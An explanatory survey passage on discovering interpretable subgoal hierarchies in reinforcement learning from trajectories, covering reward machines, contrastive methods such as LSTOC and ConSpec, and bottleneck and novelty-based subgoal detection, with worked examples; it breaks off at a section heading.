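# Discovering interpretable subgoal hierarchies in reinforcement learning agents from trajectories

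## Subgoals, trajectories and task specifications

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards those decisions bring. Trained agents can play games and steer robots, but they seldom come with an explanation of how they do it. Each attempt at a task produces a trajectory, a record of the states the agent passed through, often with a note of whether the attempt succeeded. Since at least 2001, researchers have searched trajectories for subgoals, the intermediate conditions that help an agent complete its task or that the task requires. More recent work also names the subgoals and arranges them in order, as a tree or a small automaton, so that a person can read a long run of movements as a few steps.

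### States, policies and trajectories

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the setting as a loop. The agent chooses an action, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent uses the observation to choose again. When the observation reveals the full state of the environment, the problem is a Markov decision process. Such a process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action; earlier history adds nothing. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

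A trajectory is the sequence of states, and sometimes actions, in one episode (one attempt at the task from start to finish). In many tasks the reward is sparse. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023), for instance, sets it at 1 when the agent reaches the goal and at 0 on every other step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a success on the hundredth step is worth about 0.37 at the start, and that number doesn't show which of the hundred steps mattered. Standard algorithms have to carry the signal backwards through their estimates until it reaches the early steps. *Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) argues that they converge slowly when a task has several distant key steps.

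Their paper also gives an example in which a service robot must collect a diamond at coordinates (9,9) within a limited number of steps. Its power is low and a river blocks the way, so it has to visit a charger at (0,9), then pick up either a board at (3,7) or a wheel at (7,1) to get across, and then reach the diamond. The robot observes only what is near it. It does not know about the river, or that the charger, the board and the wheel are relevant to the task. At the end of each episode it receives a single bit indicating success or failure. The charger is a required subgoal, while the board and the wheel are alternative subgoals because the robot needs only one of them.

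### Why a flat policy is hard to read

A flat policy chooses one elementary action at a time, with no intermediate structure. On a small grid, one could print it as a map of arrows. But the robot's right move from a given square also depends on whether it has charged and whether it already has a way across the river. The reader would therefore need a separate map for each stage of the task, without having been told what the stages are. When the input is a camera image and the policy is a neural network, there is no map to print. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, traces the opacity of recent systems mainly to their use of deep networks.

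The quantities an agent learns alongside its policy do not help much either. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state. Ruggeri (2025) points out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that it combines rewards from many trajectories into one number, which obscures when those rewards arrive. A value of 0.37 could mean certain success on the hundredth step or a 37 per cent chance of success on the next one.

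A hierarchy of named steps is meant to restore what the compression removed. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares two descriptions of a robot finding its way through a building. One lists the forces at the robot's joints, and the other lists steps such as "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor". A person can follow the second description and object if the robot should have stayed upstairs.

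Saulières notes that researchers originally developed hierarchical methods to improve performance and generalisation on tasks that break into parts. Of the 20 works on hierarchical policies in the survey, 12 focus on interpretability. Hierarchies are not automatically legible, however. Some methods identify each skill by a code, and their training requires only that different codes go with distinguishable behaviours, so "skill 7" may correspond to nothing a person would recognise. Hierarchies can also hinder the agent. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a badly matched decomposition can slow learning or exclude the best policy, and that finding a hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the task without one.

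### Options, and subgoals as sets of states

Hierarchies are usually formalised with options, which are temporally extended actions with three components ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start, π is the policy it follows while it runs, and β(s) is the probability that it stops on arriving in state s. For the robot, the option "go to the charger" might start anywhere, move towards (0,9) and stop there with probability 1. A high-level policy chooses among options as a flat policy chooses among single moves. The robot's successful episode consists of three such choices, however many squares it crosses.

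An option's subgoal is what the option aims to achieve. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) defines a subgoal as a classifier, a function that returns true or false for any state, so a subgoal can cover a very large number of states rather than just one. In this framework, the same classifier also determines when the option stops and supplies the reward of 1 that trains its policy.

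The difference matters because a state includes every detail of the environment. Suppose a robot learns to pick up a cup from a cluttered table, and its subgoal is the exact state in which it first succeeded. That state includes the position of every other object on the table, so the robot would need a new skill for each new arrangement. In a large, realistic environment, it may be unable to reproduce the complete state at all. Bagaria and colleagues call the use of complete states as subgoals state-reaching, and find it in most existing methods for discovering options. Designers can avoid the problem by choosing the relevant variables themselves, such as the agent's x and y position, but then part of the discovery is done by a human.

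The coordinates in the diamond task hide this difficulty, because whoever wrote (3,7) had already decided to record position. A key state is a state that a discovery method has identified as the place where the agent achieves a subgoal. It is best understood as one member of the set of states that achieve that subgoal. Working out which other states belong to the set is a further problem, and a serious one when states are images.

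### A small language for tasks

Researchers use a labelling function to connect states with words. Xu and Fekri define it as a map L: S → G ∪ {∅}, where G is a set of symbols for subgoals and ∅ means "nothing of interest". For the robot, L(0,9) = c, L(3,7) = b, L(7,1) = w and L(9,9) = d, and every other square maps to ∅. In other work, the function reads a whole transition (a state, an action and the next state) and returns a set of symbols, so several events can occur at once.

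With symbols in hand, one can write down what a task demands. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions*, introduced a small formal language for this purpose, which Xu and Fekri took over. It has three connectives: "then", written as a semicolon, "or", written ∨, and "and", written ∧. The diamond task is c;(b∨w);d. A trajectory satisfies a formula under these rules:

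- For a single subgoal g, the first state of the trajectory must not satisfy g and the last state must, so the trajectory has at least two states.
- For φ₁;φ₂, some state must divide the trajectory so that the part ending there satisfies φ₁ and the part beginning there satisfies φ₂.
- For φ₁∨φ₂, the trajectory must satisfy φ₁ or φ₂.
- For φ₁∧φ₂, it must satisfy φ₁;φ₂ or φ₂;φ₁, which amounts to doing both in either order.

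These rules constrain the order in which the agent completes subgoals, but it can work on several at once. In an example from Luo and colleagues, an agent collects wood for a boat, mines gold, then builds the boat. Its behaviour satisfies "mine gold then craft boat", although it began on the boat first. Similarly, c;(b∨w);d allows the robot to cross the board's square on its way to the charger, but that visit does not count. If the robot fetches the board before charging, it fails because it cannot then finish within the environment's step limit.

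Both papers state that the language covers LTLf, a standard logic for describing finite sequences of events, but this seems too strong. LTLf includes negation and the grammar above does not, so a rule such as "never step on a decoration" can't be translated into the language. It suits tasks that only list things to achieve and is a poor fit when there are also things to avoid.

Any formula in the language compiles into a finite-state machine, a graph that tracks progress through the task. Luo and colleagues build this graph starting from single subgoals, each of which becomes one node. For "or", they put the two smaller machines side by side and add no arrows. For "then", they draw an arrow from every end node of the earlier machine to every start node of the later one. So b∨w gives two unconnected nodes. Putting c in front adds arrows from c to b and from c to w, and putting d behind adds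 arrows from b to d and from w to d. The resulting machine starts at c and ends at d. "And" needs the largest machines, because they must track which parts the agent has already done. For n subtasks in any order, the construction needs n·2ⁿ⁻¹ copies of the smaller machines, which is 4 copies for two subtasks, 12 for three and 5,120 for ten.

The same machine can also be drawn with the stages of the task as nodes and the symbols on the arrows. The machine starts in stage u₀. The symbol c moves it to u₁ ("charged"), either b or w moves it to u₂ ("able to cross"), and d moves it to the final stage, u₃. A symbol with no arrow out of the current stage leaves the machine where it is. Xu and Fekri put symbols on the nodes when they define the task and on the arrows when they assign names, which can confuse a reader comparing the two parts of their paper.

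### Reward machines

If the arrows also carry rewards, the finite-state machine becomes a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines the simple form as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where U is a set of stages, u₀ is the starting stage, F is a set of terminal stages, δᵤ gives the next stage for each stage and set of symbols, and δᵣ gives the reward. For the robot, δᵣ is 1 when d occurs in u₂ and 0 otherwise.

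Reward machines handle tasks like these, where the reward depends on history. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent in an office must fetch coffee and take it to a particular room. The agent starts at (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back, and moves down twice to the room at (4,4). The labelling function turns these five states into the trace {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The reward machine stays in its first stage on the empty label, moves to its second stage on "coffee", stays there for two steps, and finishes on "office" with a reward of 1. If the agent had walked straight down from (4,6), it would have ended on the same square but received no reward. Position therefore determines the reward only when combined with the machine's stage, and ordinary reinforcement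 learning algorithms work again on these pairs.

Reward machines can express more than the three-connective language, including loops and conditions on what must not happen. For example, in the office world of Toro Icarte and colleagues, one machine gives a reward only if the agent delivers the coffee without stepping on a decoration. However, a reward machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite set of regular expressions can describe, so it cannot keep an unbounded count of visits to a state.

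These machines are attractive because a reader can see the subgoals on the arrows. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues extended the idea by letting one machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. In their crafting world, the machine for making a book calls smaller machines for making paper and leather, which gives a hierarchy of more than two levels.

### The subgoal tree

A finite-state machine is written in symbols. An agent that has only its own trajectories has no symbols, and what it can build from them is a structure made of key states. Xu and Fekri use a tree. They call a sequence of key states that completes the task a satisfying sequence, and the subgoal tree is the tree that all satisfying sequences form together. The diamond task has two of them:

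- (0,9), (3,7), (9,9), by way of the board;
- (0,9), (7,1), (9,9), by way of the wheel.

The tree's root has one child, (0,9). That node has two children, (3,7) and (7,1), each with a child labelled (9,9). The diamond appears twice in the tree but only once in the machine, because a tree cannot merge branches that lead to the same future. This repetition is harmless in a short task, but with ten either-or choices in a row, the node-labelled machine needs 20 nodes and the tree has 1,024 leaves. A task with a loop would make the tree infinite, so Xu and Fekri use only machines without loops.

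### Which states, in what order, under what names

A complete description of the robot's task specifies which states matter (four squares of the grid), the order in which they matter, and the name of each, such as "charger" for (0,9). Methods differ in which of these they receive and which they have to find, so their results are often not comparable, even when they appear to be.

The labelling function is the easiest to confuse with the others because it settles two of the three at once. It marks the states that matter, by giving them a label other than ∅, and it names them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) object that users of reward machines must write a suitable labelling function for each environment and task. According to Parac and colleagues, most methods that learn reward machines from experience still assume a perfect labelling function,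 and any error in it leads to a wrong machine. Their method tolerates noisy labels but still starts with a fixed vocabulary of events and a sensor for them.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, go furthest in removing this help. They infer the labelling function and the reward machine together, without seeing rewards, labels or stages. The inferred symbols have numbers instead of names, and swapping the numbers gives an equally good solution, so a person still has to say what "symbol 2" means.

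The table sets out the starting point of each family. "Given" means that the method receives the information as input.

| Family of methods | Which states matter | In what order | What they are called | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training an agent on a hand-written reward machine | Given | Given | Given | Toro Icarte and colleagues |
| Learning a machine from labelled traces | Given, sometimes with noise | Learned | Given | Parac and colleagues |
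| Grounding a written task description | Learned | Given | Words given | Luo and colleagues |
| Comparing successes with failures, then naming | Learned | Learned as a tree, checked against a given machine | Words given, matching learned | Xu and Fekri |
| Finding subgoals from novelty | Learned | No task order learned | No names | Bagaria and colleagues |
| Cutting trajectories into segments | Learned as segments | Read from the sequence of segments | Codes without meaning | Skill-inference methods in Klissarov and colleagues |
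| Inferring labels and machine together | Learned | Learned | Arbitrary numbers | Shehab and colleagues |

The methods also have requirements that the table leaves out, some of them demanding. Luo and colleagues need a model of how each action changes the environment, which their planner uses to assess whether a demonstrated action was sensible. Shehab and colleagues also need such a model, along with the agent's action probabilities after each history and an upper bound on the number of stages. Xu and Fekri don't need a model, but their agent must be able to return to the environment and collect more episodes, each labeled as a success or failure.

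## Finding subgoals by comparing successes with failures

Contrastive methods look for subgoals by comparing the states an agent visits in successful and failed episodes. An agent passes through the necessary states more often when it succeeds than when it fails, so success and failure labels from many episodes help show which steps mattered, even though a single label at the end of one episode does not.

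### What the comparison measures

Suppose the robot from the diamond task wanders through 1,000 episodes and succeeds in 100 of them. It cannot finish without charging, so it reaches the charger in all 100 successes. It also reaches the charger in 300 of the 900 failures. The charger therefore appears in 100 per cent of the successes and 33 per cent of the failures, a ratio of 3. A square that the robot crosses in the same share of successes and failures has a ratio of 1.

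*Learning from Failures* (2026) gives the general formula. Let V(s) be the probability that the agent succeeds from state s, V₀ the probability that it succeeds from the start, and d(s) the expected number of visits to s. The expected number of visits is then d(s)V(s)/V₀ on a successful run and d(s)(1−V(s))/(1−V₀) on a failed one. Dividing the first by the second cancels d(s) and leaves the odds of success from s divided by the odds from the start. For the charger, that is 100:300 divided by 100:900, or 3 again. The ratio is above 1 when the agent is more likely to succeed from s than from the start.

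Ranking squares by this ratio alone can mislead in two ways. Suppose the robot can reach the charger only through one neighbouring square, which it enters in 450 episodes. That square has a ratio of 2.6, nearly as high as the charger's, although stepping on it achieves nothing. And if the robot reaches the diamond only in successful episodes, the diamond's ratio is infinite, so this last subgoal ranks far above the first, the charger.

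### Two earlier contrastive methods

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Retrospection*, built a module called ConSpec that learns up to 20 prototypes, vectors that each represent one critical step. A neural network turns every observation into a vector too, and the cosine similarity between the two measures how well they match (1 means that they point the same way). The loss that training minimises has three parts:

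- In every success, each prototype's best match anywhere in the episode should be close to 1.
- In every failure, each prototype's best match should be close to 0.
- Different prototypes should find their best matches at different times.

The agent receives an extra reward whenever its observation matches a prototype. In one 3D task, it picks up one of two objects, waits in an empty room, and then has to stand on the object to reach an orange. This works only if the object is flat. One prototype came to match the moment when the agent picks up a flat object, either a box or a table, of any colour. It also matched black objects, which the agent had never seen in training. In a grid task with four keys, each prototype matched the collection of one particular key. These prototypes cover sets of states, as Bagaria and colleagues think a subgoal should.

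The first part of the loss works better for steps that every success requires than for steps that can replace each other. In the diamond task, a prototype for the board would match nothing in the successes that used the wheel, which would raise the loss. The network could learn to give the board and the wheel similar vectors, as it did with boxes and tables, but then the two subgoals would appear as one.

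Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, use the slightly different signal of pairs of trajectory segments with a label for the better one. They give each state a weight, add up the weighted states to score a segment, and train the weights so that the preferred segment scores higher. One penalty pushes most weights towards zero, and another discourages differences between adjacent states.

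To check the weights, they deleted steps from expert demonstrations and trained imitators on what remained. On three simulated walking and running tasks, deleting the top-weighted 10 per cent of steps cut the imitators' scores significantly, while deleting 40 per cent at random did not lower them. They also looked at the highest-weighted state in each of 60 segments from the Atari game BeamRider and judged 74.8 per cent of these states critical, though they did the judging themselves. The rest included screen flicker and flight through open space.

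### Spread credit and lost order

Xu and Fekri find two faults in this earlier work: it spreads credit to neighbouring states, and it loses the order of the subgoals. They summarise both methods in one formula that uses an importance function f, a network that gives each state a score. The formula sums exp f(s) over all the states of a success, then divides by the same sum over the success and a failure together. One state that contributes 10 gives the same total as five adjacent states that contribute 2 each, so the formula doesn't favour a sharp peak.

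Zhang and Kashima's method tends to spread weight over neighbouring states, whereas ConSpec does not, because its loss uses only the best-matching moment of each episode. Zhang and Kashima's second penalty squares the differences between neighbouring weights, so a lone weight of 1 among zeros gives a penalty of 2, while a ramp up to 1 and down again in steps of a quarter gives only 0.5. Their first penalty has the opposite effect. They report the resulting problem, that the weights locate the starts of events inaccurately. In their example, a state where the player has already lost a life gets a high weight that would be better placed on the moment the missile hits.

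The second fault, which affects both methods, is that the training signal ignores order. A robot that fetches the board before charging visits the same two squares as a robot that charges first, so ConSpec's best-match scores for those squares are the same in both episodes, even though fetching the board first leads to failure. The problem did not come up in the four-key task, where waiting rooms separated the keys. One could still sort the prototypes afterwards by the time of their best match, so Xu and Fekri go too far when they write that such methods cannot be used for ordered subgoals.

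### The discovery step in LSTOC

Xu and Fekri call their own method LSTOC, short for learning hidden subgoals under temporal ordering constraints. It looks for one subgoal at a time, starting from the last one it has found, or from the beginning of the episode if it has found none. The agent first collects successes that pass through the known subgoals in order, at least 80 to begin with. Then the algorithm proceeds as follows:

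1. Discard the part of every trajectory that comes before the last known subgoal.
2. Delete repeat visits, so that each state appears only once, at its first visit.
3. Pick a success at random and draw one state from it. Pick 64 failures at random and draw one state from each. Early states have a higher chance of selection.
4. Adjust the importance function so that the state from the success scores higher than the 64 others. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 700 updates.
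5. Take the state with the highest score in the successful trajectories as the next key state.

Step 1 makes the order of events matter again. Once the algorithm has identified the charger as a subgoal, it removes from the record any board that the robot fetched before charging, so the episode counts as one in which the robot charged and then failed to fetch anything.

Step 4 maximises the following objective, where s⁺ is the state from the success and s₁⁻ to s₆₄⁻ are the states from the failures:

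J = exp f(s⁺) / [exp f(s⁺) + exp f(s₁⁻) + … + exp f(s₆₄⁻)]

The exponentials keep every term positive, so J lies between 0 and 1. If all 65 states have the same score, J is 1/65, or about 0.015. If s⁺ scores 5 points more than each of the others, J is about 0.70. Training can increase J by raising the scores of states drawn from successes or lowering those of states drawn from failures. If a square appears equally often in successes and failures, training both raises and lowers its score, so the score gains little overall.

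According to Xu and Fekri, putting a single state in the numerator stops credit from spreading, because neighbours can no longer share it within one draw. Over 700 draws, however, the neighbours also appear in the numerator. The square next to the charger still has a ratio of 2.6, compared with the charger's 3. Only more data can separate the two, in particular more failures in which the robot enters the neighbouring square and turns away.

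### First visits

Step 2 takes its name from *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani, 2021), which defines F(s,s′) as the expected value of γᵏ, where k is the number of steps the agent takes to first reach s′ from s. If the agent never reaches s′, γᵏ counts as 0. The older successor representation adds up γᵏ over all visits to s′, so staying there raises the value. With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches a square after 10 steps and stays there forever gets 3.49 on the older measure, while an agent that arrives after 5 steps and never returns gets 0.59. On the first-occupancy measure they get 0.35 and 0.59, so the faster agent scores higher.

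Xu and Fekri use the term more simply, for a single trajectory with its repeat visits removed. The path A, B, A, B, C becomes A, B, C. Exact comparison is unreliable when the states are images, so they train an encoder and treat two observations as the same state if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.99. This can merge different places that look alike. In two of their three environments, the agent sees only a 5×5 patch around itself, so two identical stretches of empty corridor would count as one state.

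Some tasks require the agent to visit the same object twice. Deletion does not rule out these tasks, because it restarts after each known subgoal and so counts the second visit as a first one.

### Why early subgoals stand out

In step 3, the algorithm samples the state at index t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ⁻¹, which is a geometric distribution. With γ = 0.9, it draws index 5 with probability 0.066 and index 20 with probability 0.014. Over 700 updates, it therefore draws a state that is at index 5 of every success about 46 times, and one at index 20 about 9 times. For a state at index 50, the expected number of draws is 0.4, so the state will probably never appear in the numerator.

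This also shows why repeat visits are a problem. If the robot paces between two familiar squares for 20 steps before it reaches the charger, the charger moves from index 5 to index 25, and its chance of selection falls from 0.066 to 0.008. Deleting the repeats returns the charger to index 5.

Because the sampling favors early states, a single round of training on whole episodes cannot find all the subgoals. Xu and Fekri show this in maps of the importance function, trained on fixed sets of 5,000 trajectories in one environment and 8,000 in another. The first subgoal of each task had by far the highest score, and in some of the maps the most distant subgoals did not stand out from the ordinary squares around them. One task had subgoals at (20,14), (14,2) and (3,14). Visiting them in any order takes at least 35 moves from the first to the last, and at γ = 0.9 a state 35 steps after the first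 subgoal would be sampled fewer than twice in 700 draws. The subgoals therefore have to be found one at a time. Each new key state becomes index 1 of the shortened trajectories, which brings the next subgoal close enough to the start to be sampled.

The argument depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the algorithm draws index 5 only 1.16 times as often as index 20, compared with 4.9 times at γ = 0.9, so the preference for early states almost vanishes.

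Xu and Fekri say that a state's score will fall as its temporal distance grows, but they do not derive this from the objective. Given unlimited training and a flexible enough network, an objective of this kind ranks states by the probability of drawing the state from a success divided by the probability of drawing it from a failure. The geometric weights enter both probabilities, and they cancel if successes and failures reach the state at similar indices. The diamond, which no failure reaches, would then come first in every round, even before the robot has charged. This did not happen in the experiments, probably because training was short and early states received more updates. If so, training for longer could make the order worse. Xu and Fekri use 700 updates in every environment and don't report what happens with more.

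*Grounding Subgoals of Temporal Logic Tasks in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Fekri, March 2024) describes an earlier version of the method that built in the preference for early states more directly. It limited each state's importance to between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by γᵗ when scoring a trajectory. At γ = 0.9, a state at index 5 could add at most 0.59 to the score, and a state at index 20 at most 0.12. This version accepted every state above a threshold as a next subgoal, so several could qualify at once, whereas the November version accepts only the one with the highest value.

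### The detection experiments

LSTOC was tested on nine tasks in three environments. In Letter, the agent moves around a grid of letters, only some of which matter. Office is a 19×25 map with 12 rooms and items such as coffee and a printer. Crafter is a 20×20 map that the agent sees as pixels, with objects such as trees, coal and diamonds. In each environment, the first task is a sequence of three subgoals, and the others contain branches.

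Xu and Fekri compared the full method with two reduced versions, training each on 1 million transitions in Letter, 2 million in Office and 2.5 million in Crafter. One reduced version keeps repeat visits. The other deletes them but uses the older formula, which sums over all states instead of sampling them. The full method located subgoals more accurately than either. In Office and Crafter, the version without deletion did better than the version without sampling, so Xu and Fekri conclude that sampling matters more.

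The size of these differences is hard to judge because the accuracies appear only in charts. The November paper also doesn't define accuracy precisely. In the March paper, Xu and Fekri define it as the share of subgoals for which the method finds the correct state, averaged over six random tasks. The version without the first-occupancy step was the worst of the three methods compared in that earlier test, so two sets of experiments support deleting repeat visits. Neither paper tests ConSpec itself. The summed formula stands in for it, but ConSpec's loss works differently, so the results do not show that LSTOC would beat ConSpec.

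The November paper gives figures for the number of episodes needed to find every subgoal. It compares LSTOC, which keeps training its policy to return to the subgoals it has found, with an agent whose exploration policy stays fixed after the first discovery.

| Task | Episodes with LSTOC | Episodes with fixed exploration | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, task 2 | 18,123 ± 2,915 | 39,256 ± 2,567 | 54% |
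| Office, task 2 | 32,195 ± 5,623 | 56,232 ± 4,621 | 43% |
| Crafter, task 3 | 33,562 ± 4,482 | 50,172 ± 5,215 | 33% |

The reductions are substantial, but the totals remain high. A physical robot that took one minute per attempt would need about 300 hours for the Letter task, which needs the fewest attempts of the three. The counts also depend on a task machine that the user supplies in addition to the success labels. LSTOC checks its growing tree of subgoals against this machine, and if the tree has a path longer than any in the machine, it starts again with a higher threshold for the number of successes. Without such a machine, a user would not have this protection against wrong discoveries.

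### When the trajectories cover too little

Xu and Fekri argue that the discovery step always finds the correct next key state if the agent collects enough trajectories and explores randomly enough, because its successes and failures will then together cover most of the state space. They present this as an empirical finding, not a theorem. In their environments, taking a random action half of the time (ε = 0.5) was random enough.

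Coverage is necessary because the algorithm can only choose among states that appear in some success. But successes can cover most of the state space and still miss a subgoal. Suppose every success so far has included the board. The tree c, b, d then explains all the successes, which meets one of LSTOC's conditions for stopping, even though the robot has never tried the wheel. The extra rewards can make this worse by drawing the robot back to the subgoals it already knows. A user's task machine that lists the wheel would reveal the gap, but the success labels alone would not.

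Even with good coverage, a corridor that every success must pass through will look important, no matter how many episodes the agent collects. A later section discusses this problem.

Random actions also become less useful as routes get longer. With four possible moves and ε = 0.5, the agent has a 1/8 chance of taking any particular move that its policy does not prefer. A fixed sequence of five such moves comes up about once in 33,000 attempts, and a sequence of ten about once in a billion. This is less of a problem on an open grid, where many sequences lead to the same square. Hard-exploration games leave much less room for error. Xu and Fekri give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game in which some key states lie thousands of actions away. An exploration policy trained only on task completion will not reach those states, so its trajectories will not reveal the subgoals.

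The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that the comparison itself did not cause this failure. With ConSpec and simple random exploration, their agent learned to obtain the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge from as few as two successful episodes. That is far fewer than the 80 successes LSTOC waits for, though obtaining a first reward is also much easier than completing a game. They suspect that the agent learned mostly from the many failures, which are easy to collect. A Decision Transformer, which learns by imitating recorded trajectories, still scored zero after 36 lucky successes. Both ConSpec and LSTOC need some successes to compare with the failures.

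A shortage of failures matters more than a shortage of successes for anyone who wants to explain a trained agent. A competent agent rarely fails, and it tends to take the same route each time, so every square on that route appears in every success. LSTOC avoids this by making half of the actions random. It therefore finds the subgoals that the task requires, but the trained agent might not organise its behaviour around them.

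### Later work

Methods from 2025 and 2026 still compare successes with failures, but mostly for purposes other than finding subgoals. *TW-CRL* (2025) learns a reward function from both and treats the last state of every failed trajectory as a trap to avoid. That makes sense when the agent has fallen into a pit, but if the diamond robot ran out of time one square short of the board, the method would mark a useful square as a trap. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues the work on state importance by weighting each step by its similarity to steps in expert demonstrations. On robot manipulation tasks, it outperformed earlier methods that combine preferences with demonstrations, but it needs an expert who already knows which steps to take.

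In 2026 the idea spread to language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as clicks and commands. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) has a model compare successful and failed runs to find the earliest decision at which they diverged. *RMSWeb* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, works backwards from the end to find the last divergence. The earliest divergence can be harmless, since two robots may leave the start by different squares and both reach the charger. The last divergence can come after the failure is already certain. *RMSWeb* reduces this second risk by requiring the two runs to be in comparable situations just before they diverge, with similar web addresses, page elements, memory and progress. It also favors divergences that match a known type of failure. The procedure produced about 4,500 examples of critical decisions.

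*CORE* (2026) tested whether language models learn better from comparing failures with successes than from either alone. Its method writes short lessons for a model by comparing a failed piece of reasoning with a successful one, and the ablations use only a failure or only a success. Across four tasks with ten examples each, learning worked best when the method used both the comparison and a retrieval step that favours lessons that have proved useful.

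*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) notes that agents often produce no successful runs on complex tasks. In that case, it compares the steps within a single failed run and flags commands that the agent repeats without effect and actions that cause an error. This can help an agent stop wasting moves, but it cannot reveal a subgoal that the agent never reached.

*STO-RL* (2026) finds subgoals using outside knowledge instead of comparing outcomes. A language model reads the task instructions and a description of the environment, then proposes an ordered list of subgoals. The method assumes that every successful trajectory achieves all the listed subgoals in the same order. The diamond task violates this assumption if the board and the wheel are separate subgoals, and satisfies it only if the model happens to propose a single subgoal such as "able to cross the river".

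## Finding subgoals from the structure of the environment

An agent may explore for a long time before it succeeds even once, and until then a contrastive method has nothing to compare. Other methods look for subgoals in the environment itself, using how states connect, how unfamiliar a state is, or which regions the agent can reach from which others. Most of these methods can start before the first success.

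### Doorways and other bottlenecks

If two rooms of 5×5 squares are joined by a single doorway, an agent must go through the doorway to get from one room to the other. Klissarov and colleagues call such a place a bottleneck, meaning a small region that an agent must cross to reach a larger part of the environment. The agent has to reach the doorway for any task that takes it into the other room, so a skill for getting there is useful in many tasks.

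An early method, which McGovern and Barto published in 2001, still relied on success labels. It gives each state a diverse density score:

DD(s) = ∏ P(s∈τ) over the successes × ∏ (1 − P(s∈τ)) over the failures

Here P(s∈τ) is the share of trajectory τ that the agent spent in s. Because the score is a product, a single successful trajectory that avoids s makes it zero. In the diamond task, the board and the wheel would both score zero once the robot had succeeded by each route. In 2002, Stolle and Precup removed the need to sort trajectories. Their method looks for states that the agent visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks.

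Graph methods need no labels. They treat every state as a node and draw an edge from s to s′ if some action can take the agent from one to the other. The Q-Cut algorithm of 2002 then looks for the cheapest cut that separates a start state from a goal state, where the cost of a cut is the total transition probability on the edges it severs. If every move succeeds, a cut at the doorway costs 1 and a cut down the middle of a room costs 5. Betweenness, a measure from graph theory, needs no start or goal. For a state v it is

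b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v)/σₛₜ,

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum runs over all pairs of other states. If each pair counts once, the doorway scores 25 × 25 = 625, while a corner on the far side of a room scores about 2.7. The peak isn't quite where one would want it, though. The squares on either side of the doorway score about 646, because they carry almost all the traffic between the rooms and some of the traffic within their own.

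Both methods work on a graph of the whole state space, which is impractical when states are images. *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2004) reduced the problem by building small graphs from only the agent's most recent experience. Others grouped states into clusters and treated the links between clusters as skills. In 2023, Evans and Şimşek used a clustering measure that gives several levels, each with its own timescale.

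Spectral methods scale further. They use eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which states connect. In the two-room example, the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue is negative in one room, positive in the other and zero at the doorway. Neural networks can approximate these eigenvectors without listing the states, and Klissarov and colleagues report successful uses in Atari games and 3D navigation. But many of the resulting options are hard to interpret. An "eigenoption" rewards the agent for moving in the direction in which the eigenvector increases, so in the two-room example it leads the agent to the far end of a room without stopping at the doorway.

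### Short-term novelty

An agent can also find a doorway by counting its visits to each state. Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, define the novelty of a state as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits since the counts were last reset. For a group of states, n is the average number of visits. The relative novelty of a state is the novelty of that state and the ones that follow it, divided by the novelty of the ones that came before. Suppose an agent has visited its recent squares in the first room nine times each, then visits the doorway and the squares beyond it once each. The doorway's relative novelty is (1/√1)/(1/√9) = 3.

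A single high score is weak evidence of a subgoal, since an ordinary square sometimes gets one by chance. On random walks through two rooms, the doorway scored above 2 on 7.1 per cent of visits and the other squares on 0.56 per cent. The algorithm therefore uses the proportion of high scores. With the error penalties that Şimşek and Barto chose, a state with 100 visits needs at least seven scores above 2 to count as a subgoal, and a state with 1,000 visits needs at least 30.

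The algorithm found the doorway in 25 of 30 runs on the two rooms, and 96 per cent of its subgoals across all runs lay within two steps of it. This was a favourable test, because Şimşek and Barto had set the thresholds on the same two rooms, knowing where the doorway was. On a map of six rooms, the same settings produced an average of 15.3 subgoals per run. Only 30 per cent of these were doorways and 24 per cent were one step from a doorway, while nearly half were farther away.

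Their third experiment is more interesting for readers of hierarchies because most of its bottlenecks are events. A taxi on a 5×5 grid has to fetch a passenger and deliver her. Of the 25.8 subgoals in an average run, 78 per cent were reaching the passenger or picking her up, and only 4 per cent were squares where walls narrow the route. The state records whether the passenger is in the taxi, so there are in effect two copies of the map, one without her on board and one with her, and the pick-up is the doorway from the first to the second. The diamond robot's charger would be a similar doorway if the state included the battery level, but it is an ordinary square on a map of positions alone.

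### From a novel state to a few novel features

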